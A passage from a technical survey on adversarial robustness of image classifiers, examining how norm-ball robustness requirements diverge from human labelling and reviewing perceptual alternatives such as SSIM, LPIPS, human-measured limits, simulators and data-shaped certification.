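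Training with a smaller radius did not fully solve the problem. On examples at 0.3 and 0.4, networks trained at 0.2 still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Their unwanted stability extended beyond the training radius, although protection against ordinary attacks largely ends there. Adding small rotations and shifts during training brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

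### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

One of the networks came with a mathematical guarantee. Its developers had proved that for 87% of the MNIST test images x with label y,

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le 0.4.$$

Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on their 100 automatic examples at radius 0.4. It gave 96% of them the original digit's label, but its labels matched the evaluators' on only 63%. On the 50 handmade examples, they matched on 12%.

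These figures are close to what a network that never changes its answer would score. People relabelled 37% of the automatic examples, so such a network would be right on the other 63%. They relabelled 88% of the handmade examples, so it would be right on 12% of those.

The proof is still correct. It establishes the corrupted-instance version of robustness, which ignores what x′ shows. Calling the result "87% robust accuracy" suggests that the network is right throughout those balls, which also assumes that the true label stays the same up to a distance of 0.4. That assumption is about how people read digits, so no analysis of the network could have tested it.

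The guarantee also helps show how often the network is wrong. If the 50 handmade digits are typical, 88% of test digits have a relabelled image within 0.4. The network provably keeps its label throughout the ball for 87% of test digits. At least 88 + 87 − 100 = 75% of the digits must therefore be in both groups, and each of their balls contains an image that the network gets wrong. The error-region version compares the network's answer with the true label of x′, so by that version its robust accuracy at 0.4 is at most 25%, give or take about ten points because the sample is small.

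### Small photographs at 8/255

MNIST may be a special case, because its nearly black-and-white pixels allow unusually large radii. A radius of 0.4 is almost thirteen times the customary radius for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that MNIST was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii, and that the same conflict would appear on other image tasks once networks became robust enough.

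Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found this on CIFAR-10 at the customary 8/255. They first trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted curves to predict how accuracy under attack would grow with more computing power. The curves flattened near 90%. To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

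Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 altered images and then the unaltered versions, marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also labelled the altered images. The three people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, and so estimated average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, close to the level at which the curves flattened.

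The attack explains only part of the gap between 90.46% and 100%. The 90.46% implies that the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered images correctly, so they must have labelled about 89% of the unaltered versions correctly. They would have misread about 300 of these small, difficult photographs without the attack, which is almost a third of the gap.

Bartoldson and colleagues also counted the altered images that no longer fit their label. They called an image valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. Most of the rest were too unclear to identify. Without the invalid images, the network's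 accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate of human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

Only three raters, all from one team, judged the images, and they knew the images had been altered. A larger panel might recover some of the 727. But the figure could also be too low, because AutoAttack searched for images that would fool a network rather than ones that would change people's labels. On MNIST, a deliberate search by hand for images of the second kind made a large difference. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the altered images into a public online quiz so that others could answer too.

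The agreement between the human estimate and the fitted curves is suggestive but may be partly a coincidence, because the people saw images made to fool one particular network, while the curves predict how future networks would perform against attacks aimed at those networks.

The study answers the objection about MNIST. Some CIFAR-10 images lose their label at 8/255, so a classifier could get a perfect score on the usual benchmark only by giving labels that people reject. The same problem occurs in training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that, after the weaker attack used in training, looks to people like either a dog or a horse, yet the network has to learn to call it a horse.

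### Changes that move people's judgement

People may misread an altered image because the change makes it blurry or noisy. They may also respond to some of the same patterns as a network, in which case an attack on the network can push their answers toward a label the attacker chose.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with 38 people. Each picture appeared for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and participants chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers altered the pictures by 32/255 to make ten networks choose the wrong label. As a control, they flipped the same changes upside down before adding them, so that the amount of noise was the same but it no longer lined up with the picture.

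People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the controls. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 22 of 35 participants did worse with the change the right way up than upside down. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane. They chose the label the attack targeted more often than chance, which poor image quality alone wouldn't explain.

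Much smaller changes can also affect people's choices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the research behind Google DeepMind's result at 2/255, which was a slight bias in those choices rather than a new label.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, did change people's labels. They showed 119 people photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked which of nine kinds of animal was in each one. They made the changes by attacking either an ordinary network or networks trained to resist L2 changes. At an L2 size of 30, changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, while changes made with a network trained at a radius of 3 led people to give a different answer about 90% of the time.

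The researchers could also aim the change at a particular animal, which people then named 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of that animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

An L2 size of 30 is much larger than the customary radius for photographs of this size. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, it is about 20/255 per value, while the customary L-infinity ball of 4/255 contains no change with an L2 size above 6.1. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the customary ball contains relabelled photographs. It does show that random noise is a poor way to check a radius, because Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people's answers are stable under random changes of up to 30. A better check is to attack a robust network and show people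 the resulting images.

In contrast, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and fell to near chance under better controls. Much of the apparent agreement came from educated guesses based on features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. Such guessing is a good reason to distrust small effects in forced-choice experiments. It explains the 90% and 60% results less convincingly, because participants had the same nine options when the changes came from an ordinary network, and those changes hardly affected their answers.

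Adding a faint line drawing of a parachute to a photograph, or even to random noise, is a small change by the usual measures, but people see a parachute. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) gives this example and concludes that a vision system that matches human sight should not be robust to every small change.

### Which human answer is the true label?

In the definitions of robustness, the oracle is a fixed function that gives every image one label. These experiments show that a person's answer can depend on how long they look, and that someone else can deliberately change that answer.

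Viewing time is the easier problem. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had fooled people rather than changed the true class of the pictures, because someone with unlimited time would generally still give the original label. A specification can likewise define the oracle as people who may look for as long as they like. This doesn't solve the problem for the CIFAR-10 images, since the three raters in that study worked at their own pace and still misread many of them.

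Even if careful viewers also give the picture a new label, one could still argue that it really shows the original object. If the camera photographed a horse, then everyone who now sees a dog has been fooled by an attack. On this view, the true label would never change, however large the ball, and the certified MNIST network would be right about every handmade example.

A classifier receives only the pixels, so an image's history can't determine its true label. If someone alters a 3 until everyone reads it as a 5, another person could have written a 5 that produces exactly the same image, and the classifier must give both images the same answer. The label that careful people give the image is a more workable standard, even though it means that an attacker can sometimes change the true label. Elsayed and colleagues note that research on fooling people without a time limit would need a better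 source of truth than human labels.

A robustness requirement should therefore state how long human judges may look at an image, which labels they may choose from, and how many of them must agree.

### Outside the ball

Even a well-chosen ball covers only images close to the original, so a network can be robust inside it and still disagree with people about images further away. Reznik and colleagues found such disagreements when they compared people with four ImageNet classifiers, trained for robustness at 4/255, on 1,008 images.

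A search program made each image by adjusting the inputs of an image generator until one classifier confidently gave one label, such as "lion", and another confidently gave a different label, such as "race car". The images cover every pair of classifiers and every ordered pair of eight classes. Participants had no time limit.

The classifiers' chance-level agreement with people is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Every answer matched one of the two classifiers and contradicted the other, so the average over the four had to be about 50%. The informative result is that none of them had a clear advantage, even on images that all ten viewers labelled the same way. According to a simulation in the paper, a classifier that judged the images as people do would have scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, far above all four.

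A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people noticeably more often, although 17 classifiers are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

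None of this breaks a robustness guarantee, because the images did not have to lie in a ball around any natural photograph. Reznik and colleagues point out that training for local robustness gives no direct guidance about where class boundaries should be in the rest of the image space.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at that space more broadly. They considered the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step until the network's confidence passed 90%. They then measured in how many directions the resulting images varied, using the participation ratio

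$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where each λ is the variance of the images along one of their main directions of variation. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10.

For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, d is about 10. For the images that a standard network confidently puts in that class, d is about 3,060, out of a maximum of 3,072. On ImageNet, where the maximum is 150,528, d is about 20 for photographs of one class and more than 130,000 for the images that a standard network confidently puts in it. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, d was lower for those with higher robust accuracy, but it was still about 250 for the most robust ones.

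Salvatore and colleagues argue that these large sets are why adversarial examples exist. If a set extends in nearly every direction, almost any image is close to it. They support this with a simplified model in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional image space. If the ellipsoid is large enough, the average squared distance from a random image to it is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

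The squared difference between two random pixel values between 0 and 1 is 1/6 on average, and only the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent contribute to the distance. In the experiments, random images were also closer to the higher-dimensional sets. This fits the explanation but does not prove that the dimension causes the vulnerability.

The comparison with people is weaker because no people took part. Photographs from a data set represent everything people would call a cat, but people also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures. The network's images all started as noise. If the network becomes confident after a few small steps, these images still vary in nearly as many directions as the noise did. The gap between 10 and 3,060 therefore probably overstates the difference between human and machine categories.

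The images are strong evidence of a difference, though. Most of them still look like noise, and no person would confidently call them cats. Some of the images did look like the animal, but only for a few classes of the most robust networks, such as horses, dogs and deer.

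## Neighbourhoods built from perception instead of pixels

A norm ball measures change pixel by pixel, so shifting a digit by one pixel counts as a large change, while turning a 3 into a 5 can count as a small one. Researchers have therefore looked for neighbourhoods that come closer to human judgement. Some researchers compute a distance that imitates perception, some measure how much of a particular change people tolerate, and others list the changes a deployed system will encounter. These neighbourhoods can include harmless changes that a norm ball leaves out, but few keep the simple inequalities that make proofs possible.

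### Structural similarity

Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and colleagues introduced structural similarity (SSIM) in 2004 as a measure of image quality, and checked it against people's ratings of distorted pictures. It compares two images x and x′ one small window at a time. Within a window, μ is an image's average brightness and σ² is the variance of its pixels. The covariance σ with both subscripts is positive if the two images tend to be bright in the same places. The window's score is

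$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}.$$

The left-hand fraction compares brightness, and the right-hand one compares contrast and pattern. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or uniform. Identical windows score 1, and an image's score is the average over its windows. An SSIM neighbourhood contains every image that scores above a chosen threshold against the original.

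SSIM can give a higher score to a change that alters the label than to one that doesn't. Suppose the two-pixel image (0.8, 0.6) is a single window, with the usual constants of 0.0001 and 0.0009. Darkening both pixels by 0.22 gives (0.58, 0.38), which scores 0.93 because the pattern is intact. Swapping the two pixels gives (0.6, 0.8), which scores −0.91 because the pattern is reversed. People in this example judge total brightness, so they still call the swapped image "bright" but not the darkened one. Any threshold low enough to admit the swapped image also admits the darkened one. Real windows contain many more pixels, but SSIM still gives a high score to a preserved pattern whether or not the label depends on it.

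An attack can search an SSIM neighbourhood by following the gradient of the score. Searching it with a solver is harder, because the SSIM condition multiplies and divides pixel values instead of limiting each one separately. SSIM was also among the measures that did badly in the experiment by Sen and colleagues.

### Comparing images inside a network

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the internal values of a neural network when it processes two images. The network is usually an ordinary image classifier such as AlexNet. Each layer produces a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of numbers, one for every pattern that the layer responds to. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute the distance as follows:

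1. Run both images through the network and record the numbers at several layers.
2. At each position, scale the list of numbers to length 1, so that only the mixture of patterns counts and not its overall strength.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join all the numbers for an image x into one long list φ(x), and take the L2 distance between the two lists.

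Suppose a layer has four positions and responds to two patterns. At one position, the original image produces the numbers (3, 4) and the altered image produces (4, 3), while the other positions stay the same. Scaling each pair to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.283 apart. Dividing by √4, for the four positions, gives a distance of 0.141. If the altered image had produced (6, 8) instead, the distance would be zero, because (6, 8) also scales to (0.6, 0.8).

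The original LPIPS also gives the patterns weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity, and it adds up squared differences without taking the square root. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights, so their distances are on a different scale from most published LPIPS values.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, report an LPIPS distance of 0.067 for an adversarial change of up to 8/255, 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the image, and 0.006 for a nearly lossless JPEG re-encoding. A limit of 0.08 would admit all three changes, whereas an L-infinity ball would have to be very large to include the crop, because cropping moves every edge in the picture. But the crop has a slightly larger LPIPS distance than the adversarial change, so any limit that admits the crop also admits the adversarial change.

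LPIPS distances can also differ between changes that score alike on other measures. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) tests nine ways of altering photographs so that AI systems cannot easily edit them. All nine stay within 4/255 and have SSIM scores between 0.953 and 0.966, but their LPIPS distances range from 0.067 to 0.207. Some of this spread comes from the measurement, because the LPIPS comparison used photographs shrunk to one megapixel and some patterns survive shrinking better than others. Anyone setting an LPIPS limit therefore has to specify the network, the weights and the image size.

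### A limit on perceived change

Laidlaw and colleagues start from an ideal distance d*, defined as how different two images look to people. Two images are indistinguishable if d* is at most some threshold, which may depend on the image. Since nobody can compute d*, they use LPIPS instead and let the attacker choose any image in the set

$$\{x' : \lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon\}.$$

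This set is not convex, and no simple formula moves an image back to the nearest allowed one. Their strongest attack therefore lets the image leave the set at a price. It looks for the image that maximises

$$L(x') - \lambda\max\big(0,\; d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big),$$

where L is the lead of the best wrong label over the right one and d is the LPIPS distance. The penalty weight λ starts at 0.01, and the attack multiplies it by ten whenever the result lies outside the set. After five rounds, an approximate projection moves any image that is still outside back in.

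The attack works well, but a failed attack does not prove that the classifier is robust. To prove robustness, a solver would have to include the LPIPS network in its constraints as well as the classifier, and solvers for piecewise linear networks cannot exactly represent the square roots and divisions in the scaling in step 2. Laidlaw and colleagues provide attacks and a training method, but no proofs of robustness.

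They checked their choice of distance with workers on Mechanical Turk, who gave about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs of images, each a photograph and an altered copy. A worker saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then said whether the images were the same or different. Workers called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time.

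| Kind of change | Medium limit | Judged different | Large limit | Judged different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 11% | 8/255 | 39% |
| Recolouring | 0.06 | 42% | 0.12 | 75% |
| LPIPS, attack modelled on PGD | 0.5 | 9% | 1.0 | 25% |
| LPIPS, penalty attack | 0.5 | 27% | 1.0 | 45% |

Across the attacks and limits, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people judged different. This is good evidence that LPIPS can rank kinds of change by visibility. Because the correlation is between averages, it does not show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular image.

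The changes made by the two LPIPS attacks also differed in visibility under the same limit. At 0.5, people noticed three times as many of the changes made by the penalty attack as of those made by the attack modelled on PGD. The PGD-style attack may not have used the full distance allowed. Even so, a limit that seems safe with one attack may admit visible changes when another attack searches the images within that limit more thoroughly.

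Training on images from the LPIPS neighbourhood protected networks against several other kinds of change. Laidlaw and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks against four attacks: L-infinity, L2, spatial distortion and recolouring. Their best network trained this way classified 27.8% of the images correctly under all four, compared with 1.0% for a network trained only on L-infinity changes and 21.4% for one trained directly on the worst of the four attacks. It was less accurate than the L-infinity network on unaltered images (71.6% against 86.8%) and under L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 (28.7% against 49.0%).

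Under the penalty attack, the network's accuracy was 9.8%. Training on this neighbourhood helped against simpler changes, but the network still failed the perceptual requirement on about nine images in ten.

### When the distance is wrong

LPIPS usually relies on an ordinary classifier, which is easy to fool. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that distances built on such networks inherit their weaknesses. A search for a small change can then find an image that is close to the original by that measure but does not resemble it.

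An experiment in *JLD* (2026) shows that two learned distances can disagree strongly. It compared LPIPS with a distance that counts changes in a network's features only if they affect the network's output. The experiment applied changes with the same average squared pixel error to eight images, and compared each change with random noise of the same size. One set of changes was 14.5 times as large as the noise under LPIPS but only 1.23 times as large under the second distance. Another set was 1.23 times as large under LPIPS but 134 times as large under the second distance. The two distances rank the sets in opposite orders, so at least one of them must be wrong about which changes look larger.

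One remedy is to use features from a network trained to resist adversarial changes. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, found that LPIPS separated changes meant to preserve the human label from changes meant to alter it when it used an adversarially trained network, but not when it used a standard AlexNet. Zaher and colleagues add up the feature changes at several layers of a robust network, and measure the distance along a path of images that an image generator can produce. Restricting the path to these images keeps the search away from meaningless noise, but also leaves out any real image that the generator cannot produce. Robust features usually come from training against norm-bounded attacks, so the choice of norm still affects the distance.

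Another remedy is to prove a limit on how far an attacker can manipulate the distance. LipSim, a learned distance by Sara Ghazanfari and colleagues, relies on a network whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs. They trained it partly on people's choices of which of two pictures looks more like a third. In the simplest form of this idea, the distance between two images is the L2 distance between their features h, so that

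$$d(x,x') = \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_2 \le \lVert x-x'\rVert_2.$$

If an image is at distance 2.0 from x, an attacker who changes it by an L2 length of 0.5 can bring it no closer than 1.5. A small L2 change therefore cannot cause a large change in the distance, a guarantee that ordinary LPIPS lacks. However, the inequality gives only an upper limit, so two images that look completely different can still be at distance zero. The neighbourhood of radius ε also always contains the whole L2 ball of radius ε, including any images there that people would relabel. Because the bound concerns only the distance, it does not prove that a classifier is right throughout the neighbourhood.

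A distance that matched the oracle perfectly would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, so people need to check even a better learned distance.

### Limits measured on people

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured how much frost, blur or noise they could add to an image before people started making mistakes. They then required a classifier to handle the same amount.

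Their measure of visual change uses two existing formulas for image quality. Visual information fidelity (VIF) uses a statistical model of natural scenes to estimate how much of an image's visual information survives a change. It is 1 for a perfect copy and can exceed 1 if the change improves the image. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite if the formula predicts that nobody can see the change. Hu and colleagues define

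$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR}=\infty \text{ or } \mathrm{VIF}>1,\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

About 2,000 people took part in the experiments. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of noise, and participants said whether it contained a car. For ImageNet photographs, the researchers used eight transformations, including frost, defocus blur, contrast and JPEG compression. They made 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each transformation and collected five answers for every image. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

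The researchers then grouped the altered images by visual change and looked for the level at which people's performance dropped significantly. They did this separately for two requirements:

- Correctness-preservation requires the classifier's accuracy on images altered up to a limit $t_c$ to be at least its accuracy on the originals. Checking it requires the true labels.
- Prediction-preservation requires the classifier to keep its original answer as often on images altered up to a limit $t_p$ as on images that have hardly changed. It needs no labels.

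For frost, the limits were 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for predictions. People could therefore still recognise cars when only about a sixth of the visual information was left, as measured by VIF. These limits are high partly because cars are easy to spot, and they would probably be much lower for telling similar models of car apart. Anyone reusing the brightness limits should recalculate them, because the study's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 while its table gives 0.87 for both.

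The same $\Delta_v$ can affect people differently depending on the transformation. The correctness limit was 0.98 for defocus blur but only 0.48 for colour jitter, a random shift in colours. A limit for frost therefore applies only to frost, and an attacker free to choose any change with a $\Delta_v$ of up to 0.84 could probably turn the picture into something else. VIF also doesn't suit rotations and shifts, because it models a change as a local weakening of the image plus noise.

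The researchers' method for setting the limits also has a weakness. They looked for a statistically significant drop, so with fewer participants the same procedure would tend to produce more generous limits. A tolerance fixed in advance, like the one Fazlija and colleagues used, would be safer.

None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. One CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.4% accurate on the original images but 91.3% accurate on images whose contrast had been altered within the human limit. Another ranked second of seven for accuracy under JPEG compression but last for keeping its original answers, which a test of accuracy alone would miss.

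For the ImageNet classifiers, the accuracy gaps were about half a percentage point or less, and they failed partly because the test was very strict. ResNet-50 lost 0.45 points under Gaussian noise, with a standard error of 0.61 points. To pass with that much uncertainty, it would have had to be a full point more accurate on the noisy images than on the originals, which was impossible because its accuracy on the originals was already 99.5%.

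Both requirements concern averages, so a classifier can meet them and still fail on particular altered images. Hu and colleagues checked the requirements by drawing random parameters for each transformation. Random sampling suits weather and camera faults, which are not chosen to fool the classifier, but it does not test resistance to an attacker.

### Transformations and simulators

If the relevant changes are known, a requirement can define the neighbourhood directly through them. With a transformation T and a set C of permitted parameter values, it is

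$$N(x) = \{T(x,c) : c \in C\}.$$

For a rotation, C might be all angles from −5 to 5 degrees. We can then decide whether an image belongs to the neighbourhood without measuring a distance, and people only have to check that the label still applies at every angle in that range.

Suppose dimmer light may darken the two-pixel image (0.8, 0.6), multiplying both pixels by the same factor a. The classifier's score becomes 3a − 2, so it answers "bright" as long as a is above 0.667. The total brightness becomes 1.4a, so people call the image bright as long as a is at least 0.714. The classifier is therefore provably right for every a from 0.72 to 1. The darkest of these images, (0.576, 0.432), is 0.224 away from the original in L-infinity. A ball of that radius would also include (0.58, 0.38), which people call dark. Because the requirement permits only one kind of change, it can include images farther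 from the original than any safe L-infinity ball can.

Transformations should be chosen systematically, because it is easy to forget one. Hu and colleagues started from a published checklist of hazards for computer vision and kept the 954 of its 1,470 entries that were relevant to single images. They found that 45 of 50 transformations in two software collections corresponded to a hazard on the list, and that 31 of those 45 could vary continuously. They tested eight of the 31, each matching a different entry.

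Researchers have also developed methods that certify classifiers against such transformations. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting guarantees as easy to interpret but restricted to transformations fixed in advance. Separate guarantees for rotation and blur do not cover an image that is both rotated and blurred. Covering such an image requires a neighbourhood with both parameters.

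A simulator extends the idea to whole scenes. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, consider a simulator g that turns a description s of a road scene into an image. The description lists the pedestrians, the weather and so on. They write a safety property Φ for a classifier f as

$$\forall s \in S: \quad \Phi\big(s,\, f(g(s))\big).$$

The description already specifies whether a pedestrian is present, so the simulator replaces the labelling oracle. One way to define a neighbourhood of a scene is to fix the pedestrians and vary only the weather and camera angle. The solver then analyses the simulator and the network together.

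In the toy example in *CAMUS*, a small network has to raise an alert if a black-and-white image has a white pixel in its lower half. An image of 9 × 9 pixels has 2^81, or about 2.4 × 10^24, possible versions, too many to test one at a time, but the constraints take only a few lines to write. The abstract reports a completed verification, but the body defers the experimental results to later versions. The paper also leaves open how to write a realistic simulator as logical formulas. Even a completed proof would cover only images that the simulator can produce, so it would not cover a pedestrian who looks different from the simulated ones.

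### Neighbourhoods shaped by the data

Niazi and colleagues use the training data to determine the directions of change. Their method finds the 500 training images closest to x in L2 distance and calculates the directions in which these neighbours vary most. It then adds random noise to x many times, with more noise in those directions, and outputs the label that the classifier gives most often.

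If the classifier gives that label with probability at least p, the method certifies an ellipsoid around x. The ellipsoid's half-width in direction j is

$$r\sqrt{\lambda_j}, \qquad r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the neighbours in that direction and σ is the chosen noise level. $\Phi^{-1}$ here is the inverse of the normal distribution function, unrelated to the safety property above. With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, r is 1.28, so the ellipsoid extends 1.28 standard deviations of the neighbours' own variation in each direction. Because p comes from random samples, the certificate has a small permitted chance of being wrong, 0.1% in these experiments.

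On 100 test photographs of faces, where the task was to say whether the person is smiling, the method certified correct answers for 86% at σ = 1. Ordinary noise, equally strong in every direction, gave 45%, and at that level the classifier answered "no smile" every time. The comparison is uneven because, as Niazi and colleagues point out, equal σ does not mean changes of equal size. For their method, σ = 1 means as much variation as the neighbours show, while for ordinary noise it means noise as large as the whole brightness range. Their additional tests with matched sizes suggest that restricting the noise to directions found in the data accounts for much of the benefit.

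A more serious problem is that the true label may change inside the ellipsoid. The method picks neighbours by pixel distance, whatever their labels, and Niazi and colleagues report that the resulting changes include altered smiles and opened or closed mouths. A certificate for a smile classifier could therefore guarantee the answer "smiling" for a face that is not smiling. The experiments did not include a human check of whether labels changed. Using only neighbours with the same label would probably help, but would not guarantee that every image between them has that label.

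The ellipsoid also has zero width outside the directions in which the 500 neighbours vary, so it excludes most changes as small as 1/255 per pixel, including typical adversarial ones. The guarantee assumes that the noise chosen for x stays the same when the input changes to x′. A deployed system that received only x′ would find the neighbours of x′ and use different noise, so the certificate does not directly cover its answer.

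The approach suits aligned data, such as centred faces, where neighbours in pixel space are likely to be similar. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary photographs are harder, because the same object can appear anywhere in the frame.

### Letting the label change inside a large ball

Addepalli and colleagues keep the L-infinity ball but drop the assumption that every image in it has the original label. They want a classifier to keep its answer on images in the ball that people would still label as before, and to change it on images that people would relabel. This amounts to the error-region requirement, with an exemption for images that fit no label.

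Ordinary adversarial training works poorly at large radii. It still rewards the answer "frog" when an altered image of a frog begins to look like a deer. With one standard method on CIFAR-10, increasing the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%.

Their alternative mixes two predictions. If f(x) is the classifier's list of label probabilities, the training target for some of the strongly altered images is

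$$\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)f(x+\hat\delta),$$

where $\hat\delta$ is an equally large or larger adversarial change and α sets the mixture. Suppose the classifier gives "frog" a probability of 90% on the original and 30% after the larger change. With α = 0.5, the target for "frog" is 60%, so the classifier may become less certain as the picture becomes less frog-like. In alternate steps, training uses changes with a low LPIPS distance, which are more likely to preserve the label, and keeps the original prediction as the target.

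With a large network, this method and the leading alternative were both about 85% accurate on unaltered images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, this method was 58.0% accurate and the alternative was 56.2% accurate. At 16/255, against attacks chosen because they tend not to change the label a person would give, the figures were 35.3% and 30.9%.

Such a classifier can score worse on the usual measure of robustness. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both the mixed targets and LPIPS from a smaller network's training, its accuracy under a strong attack at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell by three points. Some of that apparent robustness may come from keeping labels that people would change.

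The main weakness is that the new labels come from the classifier's own predictions rather than from people. If the classifier wrongly predicts a deer, training can reinforce the mistake. The method also trains in the ordinary way up to 12/255, on the assumption that these changes are imperceptible, although Bartoldson and colleagues found images that lost their label at 8/255. In the study, low-contrast images appear to change their label at smaller radii than high-contrast ones, so contrast could help to set a separate radius for each image, provided that people check the result.

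### Choosing a neighbourhood

| Neighbourhood | How an image gets in | Human data | What can search it | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | its score is above a threshold | ratings of image quality | attacks | admits relabelled images whose pattern is intact |
| LPIPS | its network features are close | similarity judgements; visibility test by Laidlaw and colleagues | attacks | changes can fool the distance |
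| Learned distance with a proved bound | its features are close, in a network that cannot increase distances | similarity judgements | attacks; proofs only about the distance itself | different-looking images can still be close |
| Measured limits (Hu and colleagues) | a known transformation stays below a visual-change limit | recognition test with about 2,000 people | random tests | limits apply to one task, data set and transformation |
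| Named transformations | its parameters lie in a set range | none, unless someone checks the range | attacks, certification methods, some solvers | leaves out unlisted changes and combinations |
| Simulator (*CAMUS*) | the simulator can produce it | none | a solver, if the simulator is simple enough | real scenes differ from simulated ones |
| Data-shaped ellipsoid (Niazi and colleagues) | it varies as nearby data do | none | statistical certification | can include other labels; leaves out most small changes |
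| Large ball with mixed labels (Addepalli and colleagues) | it lies in the L-infinity ball | none | attacks, during training | the classifier's own errors become targets |

A norm ball is still the most practical choice for a proof, with a radius that people have checked on the images in question. Named transformations with one or two parameters are a good addition because they cover large harmless changes that the ball leaves out. A learned distance is a poor basis for a proof even if a solver can handle it, because an error in the distance becomes an error in the requirement.

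Learned distances are much more useful in testing, where they only guide the search and people can inspect whatever it finds. A tester can run attacks within an LPIPS limit, repeat them with a distance based on robust features, and show people every image on which the classifier changed its answer. If people still give the original label, the classifier has made a real mistake, even if the distance was inaccurate. The tester should also show people a sample of strongly altered images on which the classifier kept its answer, since people may now label these differently.

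If the changes in deployment are known, it is best to list them and measure people's limits for each, as Hu and colleagues did. A team building a roadside camera could test frost, blur and low light on images from that camera, separately and in the combinations it expects. The team would have to repeat the measurement for a camera with a different resolution, since the correctness limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but only 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

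## Checking the local property at one input

Even a small ball contains too many images to run through a classifier one at a time. Checkers therefore search for a counterexample, which is an image in the ball that the classifier labels differently from the original input. Finding one disproves the property, and proving that none exists establishes it.

Katz and colleagues call a network N δ-locally-robust at an input x₀ if

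$$\forall x: \quad \lVert x - x_0\rVert \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(x_0).$$

This is the prediction-change version, with δ as the radius. For the corrupted-instance version, a tester replaces N(x₀) with the true label of x₀. Such a checker cannot check the error-region version unless someone can write the oracle as a formula.

### Writing the question for a solver

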